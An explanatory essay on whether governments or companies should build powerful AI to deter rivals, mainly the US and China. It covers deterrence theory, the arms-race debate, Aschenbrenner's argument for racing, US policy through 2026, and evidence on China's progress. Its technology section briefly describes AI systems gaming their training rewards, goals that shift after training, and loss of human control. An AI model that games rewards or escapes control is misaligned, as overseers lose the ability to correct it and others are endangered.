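# Building Powerful AI to Deter Rivals: The Case, the Mechanisms and the Risks of an Arms Race

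## What does it mean to build AI in order to deter a rival?

Building AI to deter a rival means that a government, a group of governments or a company develops powerful artificial intelligence so that nobody else can use such AI to dominate or coerce it. The idea comes from the nuclear age, when states built bombs largely to keep other states from using theirs. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI with general human-level ability, and in 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Opponents argue that such a programme helps create the danger it is meant to counter. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of three dangers: the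 rival may get there first, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI, whoever builds it.

### The technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, but writers disagree about which people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult and proposes scoring models on the cognitive tests that psychologists give to humans, with 100% counting as AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets it lower, at roughly median human ability, and adds that the first such system will already beat people at many tasks, since current models do. Other definitions depend on which jobs a system could do, or on its effect on the whole economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore advises decision-makers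 to treat AGI as a family of concepts with different strategic implications. That seems right, because a government that fears a rival's AGI may have in mind a vast supply of cheap office labour or a machine that designs weapons, and it would prepare for these differently.

Superintelligence (often written ASI) is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Strategists care about it because AI systems that do AI research could produce better AI researchers, which could produce better ones still, so a lead of a few months might widen very fast. A lead that lets its holder dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. Whether AI could give anyone such a lead is one of the main points in dispute.

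Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is difficult partly because developers train systems with rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Another difficulty, which Rendall and colleagues point out, is that many different goals could produce good behaviour in training, and some of them would lead to different behaviour later. Loss of control is the outcome people fear if alignment fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in that year's International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

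The comparison with nuclear weapons fails when it comes to control. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, nuclear security ultimately depends on controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. A warhead has no aims of its own, but a very capable AI might, so whoever builds one as a deterrent also has to control the AI itself.

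### Deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an act before it happens. Strategists usually consider it harder to make someone do something or stop doing it, which is called compellence. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as with troops on a border or a hardened power grid. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens retaliation. A rival can more or less inspect defences, but the effect of a threat depends on whether the rival believes the defender would carry it out.

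Deterrence also needs a promise not to act if the rival holds back, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take a state that is thinking of using its AI to shut down a neighbour's power grid. Success is worth G to it and has probability p. The neighbour threatens a punishment that would cost the attacker C. The attacker puts the chance of suffering that punishment at q if it attacks, and at r if it does not. Attacking is then worth pG − qC and holding back is worth −rC. Deterrence works when holding back is worth more, which comes to:

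pG < (q − r)C

Deterrence holds when pG < (q − r)C, where p is the chance that an attack succeeds, G is the attacker's gain from success, q is the chance of punishment if it attacks, r is the chance of punishment if it doesn't, and C is the harm the punishment does. Denial lowers p, threats raise q and C, and a promise not to punish a rival that holds back lowers r. If the attacker expects the same punishment either way, the right-hand side is zero and no punishment is severe enough to deter. Suppose G is 100, C is 200, and p and q are both 0.5. If r is zero, the threat deters because the expected gain from attacking is 50 and the expected harm is 100. If r is 0.3, attacking adds only 40 to the expected harm, so the threat fails even though it is as severe and believable as before.

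The historical record suggests that governments neglect assurances. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, reports in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to *The Art of Coercion* (2025), that American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances. Pauly points to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a government takes to make its threat credible tend to make its promise of restraint less credible. One of his cases is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's government destroyed its weapons programme and let inspectors in, though it never disclosed everything, and its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions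 without inspectors", and defied the demands.

The promise that accompanies a threat need not be friendly. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes general reassurance, "I mean you no harm", from the conditional kind that a threat requires, in which the target escapes harm only by complying. A target may also comply without fully believing the promise. Muammar Qaddafi took that risk in 2003 when he gave up Libya's nuclear programme, after American and British officials had worked hard to persuade him that they would not attack if he did. Eight years later, American and British airpower helped to topple him.

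The dilemma looks especially awkward for AI. A very large lead would make a builder's threats credible, but it would also leave a rival that had held back with no way to enforce the builder's promise.

### The security dilemma and the arms race

Even a purely defensive programme can frighten a rival. Jervis (1978) gives the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observing that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A person can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone but burglars. Before the First World War, however, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a fleet in turn, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while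 no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. On Jervis's reading, Grey was half right, because German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

The dilemma is sharper when being caught behind would do more harm. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to remain secure even if it let the Soviet Union gain a lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. People who disagree about AI programmes today often likewise disagree about how badly the party in second place would fare, and how quickly.

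An arms race is narrower than military competition. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, in which two or more nations of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of the rivalry itself. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25. A state that modernises its forces with a competitor in mind does not meet this definition by doing so alone. Scharre found no AI arms race, citing an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. He thought "security dilemma" was a better description.

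The number is now six years old and does not settle the question for 2026. Scharre's other point, that most AI investment is private and does not go into weapons, has held up better. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), likewise describes a profit-driven industry that measures itself by revenue and market share. But if general-purpose AI turns out to be a main source of military power, then a commercial data centre adds to a country's strength, and a test that counts only military budgets will miss it.

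The word "race" also implies a finish line, which an arms race in Wallace's sense does not need. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has none. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but a country ahead in AI could make its victory permanent only by conquering its competitor, disabling it or forcing it into submission. They also suspect that the metaphor is self-fulfilling, since each government reads the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent. Superintelligence is the obvious candidate for a finish line, so their argument will be less persuasive to people who expect it to bring a sudden and lasting advantage than to people who expect a long contest with changing leaders.

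### Four different aims

Calls for a national AI programme have at least four different aims, and these require different things. Advocates often speak of deterrence, leadership and defence as though one effort served them all.

Matching means building AI as capable as a rival's so that the rival gains no usable advantage. It works mainly by denial, since the rival's AI cannot overcome the defender's systems if the defender has equally capable AI. A state that wants only to match can accept second place as long as the gap stays too small to exploit, but it must keep developing its AI for as long as the rival does.

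Getting ahead of a rival is a more ambitious aim than matching it, and it is the one American officials usually state. The AI Action Plan calls for "global dominance". Some people want a lead for the power it would bring. Others want it for safety, because they think a developer who is months ahead can use some of that time to work on alignment. In either case, the rival sees someone trying to become stronger than it is, which makes a promise of restraint hard to believe. Two states also cannot both be ahead, though they can roughly match each other.

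Defending against a rival's AI may not require frontier AI. It includes securing computer networks, preparing for new biological weapons and keeping nuclear forces hidden. The Modern War Institute essay gives the hypothetical example of swarms of underwater drones that mimic a missile submarine's signature, so that an enemy with superb AI-driven sensors still cannot tell which contact is real. This kind of defence alarms others least, but it can still alarm them. For example, a rival that relies on its missiles for deterrence may see a good missile shield as preparation for a first strike.

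Threatening a rival's AI project is meant to discourage the rival from developing AI, whereas matching and defending are meant to discourage it from using AI. A state could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, and it could be capable of both without having a frontier model of its own. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each side deters the other by threatening to disable its project. If the threat fails and the state carries it out, it is making a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

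These aims are hard to tell apart from outside, because a country needs the same chips and engineers whether it wants parity or supremacy. AI is also harder to count than ships or missiles. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces on paper filters. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that no equivalent signal will reveal the first superintelligence. A government may sincerely intend to stop at parity but be unable to prove it, so its rival will probably plan for the worse case.

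### Who might build, and in what form

Most writers assume the builder is a superpower, because the United States and China have the money, the chips and the engineers. A middle power, meaning any other state with real economic or military weight, might build because it distrusts both or doubts that an ally would protect it. Several such states might form a coalition and share the cost. Finally, the builder might be a company founded by people who were worried about AI and wanted a say in how it develops. The leading example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021. It hopes that safer practice will spread to other developers, which it calls a race to the top. The term "deterrence" fits a company only loosely, because a company has no army and cannot lawfully punish anyone. It can offer an example, some bargaining power, and perhaps a capable model in hands it considers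 safer.

The form of the programme matters as much as who builds it. In a state laboratory, the government employs the scientists and owns the result, which makes secrecy easy and public debate difficult. The Manhattan Project worked this way, and its scientists were kept in enforced isolation. In a consortium, several governments or firms pool money and computing power and have to agree on who controls the product. The most radical version goes back to the American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers now want a similar international monopoly over advanced AI research. A government can instead contract private firms, which is quicker, but the firms keep their own customers and motives. The cheapest option is to buy access to a model that someone else has built and runs. That may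 be enough for defence, but it is a weak basis for deterring the supplier's own government, which could order the service cut off.

Contracts with AI companies also make it harder for a government to promise restraint credibly. Pauly finds that a government that threatens another must show that it alone decides whether to punish, because the target will otherwise fear that a third party will punish it anyway. A government whose AI comes from several competing companies would have to vouch for all of them when it told a rival that it was holding back.

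As of December 2026, private firms build the frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax in China. Governments are eager customers. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy in January to make the American military an "AI-first" force, as the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame records, and has ordered AI into a variety of military systems. Governments also fund research, though private investors supply far more of the money. Washington's record as a regulator is mixed. President Trump rescinded the basic safety-reporting requirements that President Biden had placed on AI companies, on the view that rules slow the country down in its race with China, but his administration has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese buyers under certain conditions.

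## What is the case for building?

Advocates of a national AI programme seldom set out their argument step by step. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever abstains from building it.
2. It converts into military and economic power.
3. A hostile state that had it first could coerce everyone else.
4. Only comparable AI can prevent that.
5. A lead over the hostile state buys time to make AI safe.

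Without the claim about buying time, the argument supports matching a rival but gives no safety reason to stay ahead. The best-known version of the full argument is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* covers all five steps.

### The premises in their strongest form

The claim that powerful AI will come anyway depends on how many actors could build it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks there are enough of them to make a pause infeasible. Aschenbrenner described how China could build powerful AI. He estimated that Chinese chips were two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, which a determined state could make up for by spending more. In a decade, China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United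 States has in total. American laboratories also guarded their secrets so poorly that spies could steal the algorithms China lacked, or even a finished model.

Others could build powerful AI, but it would presumably arrive later if the United States held back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters, by performance, at about 75 percent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 percent. If China can steal from an American programme, that programme also brings forward the day when China has powerful AI. Aschenbrenner accepts this, and wants the laboratories locked down very soon.

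Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model for how AI could become military power. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He expects superintelligence to do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI might give as large an advantage as the coalition had. If AI systems improve one another fast enough, he thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. He also thinks such a lead could defeat a nuclear arsenal, using sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for each missile. His argument depends on this claim because a country that can still destroy its attacker is hard to coerce.

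On coercion, Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend and that they might behave responsibly. He thinks the stakes are too high to count on it, partly because a dictatorship could become permanent if robots replaced the soldiers and police who might rebel. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026, calling the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition. The company sells frontier AI, so it has a commercial as well as a political interest in American leadership. The reasoning also has a gap, because a government that uses AI to repress its own people does not thereby gain the means to dominate other countries.

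The argument from fear of a hostile first mover applies equally to China. An official in Beijing who distrusts Washington can follow the same five steps and conclude that China must build. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it.

A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can compensate with other strengths, but Aschenbrenner believes that nothing could make up for lacking superintelligence, so only comparable AI would deter a rival that had it. He also dismisses treaties. He argues that by the time both governments took AI seriously enough to sign one, each would believe that a few months' delay might leave it permanently behind, and would expect the other to abandon the treaty and race ahead.

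If a lead of a few months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks, a country that gets comparable AI a few months late gets little protection from it. Parity can deter only if short leads matter less than he thinks, and those who agree with him will want to win the race rather than match their rivals.

Aschenbrenner also recommends winning on safety grounds. He says the leader can "cash in" part of its lead. It might pause for six months when progress is fastest to make surer that its systems are safe, or move a large share of its computing power into alignment research. A country that was two years ahead could take the six months and still be 18 months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would fall behind, so he expects that it would keep racing without any margin. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission. But he also concedes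 that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which uses up some of the time that a lead is supposed to provide.

Even if all five premises are true, it doesn't follow that a country should race. Mateusz, in an analysis at the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes the claim that the United States could gain a decisive advantage from the claim that racing for one is its best option, given how rivals might react. They might start their own programmes, or attack before the American one succeeds. A country can finish an arms race stronger than its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

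### What the US government has set up

The argument reached the US government in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project with the stated purpose of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Mateusz summarises criticism by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the Commission had cited no evidence for its claims that China's government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

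The Trump administration adopted the goal of winning the AI race, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not create a state laboratory to pursue it. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide for its clients, summarizes the plan as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control. These measures help private firms build, make the government a better customer and keep technology from rivals.

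Two later initiatives have names that suggest something closer to the Manhattan Project. One is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme from November 2025. Mammoth Times' *America's AI Gambit* (2025) gives its purpose as scientific discovery. The programme may well produce useful science and specialised AI models, but it is not an attempt to build a general-purpose frontier model for the state.

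The other is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's responsibility should be, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

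So neither body builds a frontier model, and the government gets its frontier AI from companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records agreements from May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks. In September the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and a voluntary industry accord. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump has said that his team would "look into" the public owning a stake in AI companies, according to R&D World, but a stake would not necessarily give the public control over the companies' research.

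### How AGI could become power, and what slows it

The premise about conversion is the most important of the five, because a rival's AI is dangerous only to the extent that it gives the rival power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI develops. It argues that AGI does not automatically lead to dominance, and that the benefits of using it in a given way have to outweigh the drawbacks.

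Cyberattack is probably the quickest route to power, since software needs no factory. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, even before those systems are widely deployed. New weapons take longer because, although an AI system might design a better interceptor in an afternoon, someone still has to find the materials, build a production line and test the result. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories, which makes his forecast depend on progress in robotics as well as AI.

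Economic growth is slower still but may matter more. OpenAI argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, which let sailors work out their longitude, was made for commerce but also extended the reach of European navies. Steamships and quinine later let European armies push further inland. If AI follows this pattern, the country that adopts it most widely could gain more than the country that invents it, as several middle powers hope.

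Sceptics of sudden change agree with *Superpowers and AGI* about adoption. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that industries need many complementary innovations before they benefit from a capable AI system, and that these spread only as fast as people and institutions can adapt. It also argues more broadly that writers on catastrophic risk confuse capability with power. A model may be able to plan a supply chain perfectly, but it has no power over one until somebody connects it. This objection is strong against forecasts of an economic takeover within months, but weaker against warnings about cyberattack, because the attacker does not need the victim's institutions to adopt anything.

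Even overwhelming force may not get a state what it wants. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that hypothetical "wonder weapons", such as a cyberattack that disarms an enemy completely or sensors that reveal every nuclear weapon, would change war dramatically, but that strong states would still struggle to turn military capability into political results. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and, as an extreme case, North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal. Its few inhabitants, who have stone-age technology, have violently driven off every attempt at contact because nobody is willing to do what it would take to subdue them.

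These cases are less reassuring than they look, because occupying and remaking a country is much harder than forcing it to give up an island or stay out of a war. The limit in North Sentinel is also moral, and it protects people only from a winner that has scruples. The comparison therefore weakens American hopes of spreading democratic values through AI supremacy more than it weakens the fear of a ruthless state with the same advantage.

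### How long does a lead last?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 to mean an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". Most estimates of AI's effects fall well short of that, so the case for building depends heavily on whether a smaller lead would grow or shrink.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers whether the leader could reach a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. One of its two arguments is that growth after AGI may be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose a follower always stays exactly one year behind the leader on the same path. The leader's economy is 1.03 times as large as the follower's when annual growth is 3 percent, 1.3 times as large at 30 percent, and four times as large at 300 percent.

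The main objection is that ideas spread, because secrets leak, engineers change jobs and rivals copy. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal rate, stolen ideas would not arrive 100 times faster to compensate. That seems right for secrets that people have to pass on and understand, but it is less clear for a stolen model, which could start doing research for its new owner immediately.

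Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, models the question with two competing economies. One has a temporary head start in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI and in hardware. Where hardware is plentiful, the outcome turns on four numbers. Let a be the rate at which the technology gap would close if left alone, and b the rate at which the gap in deployment would close. Let β measure how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ how much better technology speeds up its use. The gaps then keep widening when

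βρ > ab

If a and b are both 0.2 a year, their product is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.1, the feedback is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the follower catches up. With both at 0.3, the feedback is 0.09, and the leader pulls away permanently even though its AI never improves itself. If AI does improve itself strongly enough, the technology gap can widen without this feedback. There is also a third route, in which a richer leader buys more hardware and grows richer still.

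Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. Investment responds quickly in half of the simulations and slowly in the other half. The table gives the share of runs in which the gap tends to close, and the share in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Length of head start | Gap closes (fast investment) | Gap closes (slow investment) | Hundredfold gap (fast investment) | Hundredfold gap (slow investment) |
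|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Whether the follower eventually catches up depends on how strong the feedbacks are, and the length of the head start makes almost no difference. But if the gap is widening, a longer head start makes it more likely to become enormous within 20 years. A government may therefore gain very little from a few extra months if the feedbacks are weak, and a great deal if they are strong.

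There are no data for several parameters, including β and ρ, so Sytsma let them range from zero to one. A different range would have produced different percentages, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it. The more useful finding is that a follower that acts while the gap is small gets much more for its effort than one that waits, though little helps once AI is rapidly improving itself. A rival that believed this would have a reason to take drastic action early.

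Policy also affects how long a lead lasts. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that Washington can make catching up harder or easier by tightening or loosening export controls. It also argues that American policymakers should plan for several possible futures, since they cannot know how fast AI will progress or how hard it will be to copy.

### What does the winner do next?

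The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what the United States would do with its lead if it built AGI a year before China. The first AGI would prove that AGI is possible and give other countries something to steal or imitate, so they would start crash programmes of their own. If they all had AGI a year later, it would be hard to say what the United States had gained by building it first.

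The first possible answers on Gwern's own list are that the winner could hack rival programmes on a massive scale, or bomb them with United Nations approval. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that a former national security adviser wants the United States to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. But a country willing to launch such strikes might not need to win the race first, and it would risk war with a nuclear power.

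The winner could instead share its AI with countries that accept its conditions. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules worldwide, as it once offered help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that agreed not to build bombs. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* similarly proposes that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition. The nuclear precedent is a poor fit for the main rival, however. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped keep nuclear weapons from spreading to many other states, but the Soviet Union and China already had the bomb when it opened for signature in 1968.

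Or the winner could enjoy a year of very fast growth while its rivals catch up. Gwern presents this as absurd, but it makes sense under either of two assumptions. If the feedbacks in Sytsma's model are strong, the rivals will not catch up, so growth is itself the plan. If the winner only ever wanted to match its rival, it has not failed when the rival reaches parity.

Gwern rejects asking the AGI for a solution, because a cleverer adviser does not help if the government would refuse to carry out any workable plan. His example is John von Neumann, who wanted to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union had its own nuclear arsenal. Bombing Moscow might have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked what came next as soon as they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb project.

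RAND has proposed a strategy for delaying the choice, called "Freedom of Action", which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. The United States would keep its options open by spending money now on safety research, tools to see what AI systems at home and abroad can do, technology to verify agreements, and emergency plans. That is sensible under uncertainty, but a government with a one-year lead would still have to choose before the year ran out.

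Gwern also asks who the "you" is in these plans, and why anyone should expect the people in charge to follow them. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a government that will give up part of its lead for safety just when the lead seems most valuable. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order that included a 90-day review window for AI. R&D World reports that he called off the signing hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks phoned to argue that the delay would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. He later signed a nearly identical order.

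## Is there a rival racing to superintelligence?

The case for building assumes that a hostile state might reach powerful AI first, and in the American debate that state is China. China clearly competes in AI, but the public evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence looks thin. If it isn't racing, a programme meant to deter it could lead it to start.

### Who promotes the story of a race

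In "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes the claim that China is racing the United States to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. He concludes, in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, that people and organisations associated with the United States constructed and promoted nearly all of this narrative. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a similar argument, that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

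"When the chips are down", an April 2026 companion paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, examines how the story spread and who gained from it. One of the four presents much of this material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces the story through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying documents, defence contracts, donations and careers. That account begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

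Other companies have used the argument too. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they asked for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, said the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every policy proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data.

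The paper also traces the story to people whose main worry was AI itself. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research centres that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking, and several officials behind the 2022 export controls on advanced chips came from the same circles. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI became concern that China in particular might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". The two groups often want opposite policies. Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to win, but Anthropic wants to keep chips from China and Nvidia wants to sell them there.

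This kind of research shows who spread an idea and who profited from it, but not that the idea is false, since a company can make money from a true warning. Transformer concedes that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so it does not seem to be protecting its allies. Whether the race is fictional depends on what is happening in China.

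### What China's government and companies are doing

China's most detailed national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on using AI across industry, with the economy and an ageing population as the most urgent concerns. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests wide application more than a machine that surpasses people. The state's chief economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI by the American method would need.

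The companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Transformer counters that Chinese companies invest only a fraction of what American ones do. Zhipu, for example, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending is weak evidence of low ambition when American export controls limit what the money can buy. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, one speaker quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips.

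Several Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If he is right, any account of the competition should cover Chinese robotics as well as chatbots. American officials who look only for a Chinese version of OpenAI could overlook a project that takes this approach.

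*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan for the AI industry, and a Reuters report that the authorities told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel instruction shows that the government thinks these experts know something valuable. But a government that wanted AI for its factories would also lend to the whole industry, so the lending is little evidence of a race to superintelligence.

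Rendall and colleagues point out that AI technology is not yet kept as secret or controlled as tightly as nuclear technology was during the nuclear arms race. China lets its companies give away some of their best models, while the United States never let private firms publish bomb designs.

Some in China also talk of winning. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1 model after its release in January 2025. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as a model that had come out of nowhere and put China in front. American officials treated it as proof that export controls had gaps, and concluded that they needed more of them. Users of the Chinese site Zhihu were less enthusiastic than Xinhua, and pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

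Chinese officials seem less worried than many Americans about AI escaping human control. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, reports that Beijing rejected a wave of such warnings in September as "fearmongering". The columnist thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. This is somewhat reassuring, because a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously is unlikely to risk everything to build it first. But if that government came to believe superintelligence was powerful and still dismissed the danger, it would be a reckless competitor.

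On this evidence, China has companies that want to reach the frontier and a state that backs AI as an industry, but no visible crash programme for superintelligence. That could change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. Liu and Widder describe how this could happen. Officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, which other people then cite as proof of the race.

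### How far behind are Chinese models?

The usual way to measure the gap between the United States and China is to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the lag between the two groups roughly measures the lag between the countries.

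*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337, compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

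Others have used different tests. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running list of estimates, *Open-weight models*, in which the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Barry found a longer lag in hacking ability for GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

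| Source | What the tests measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Best open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
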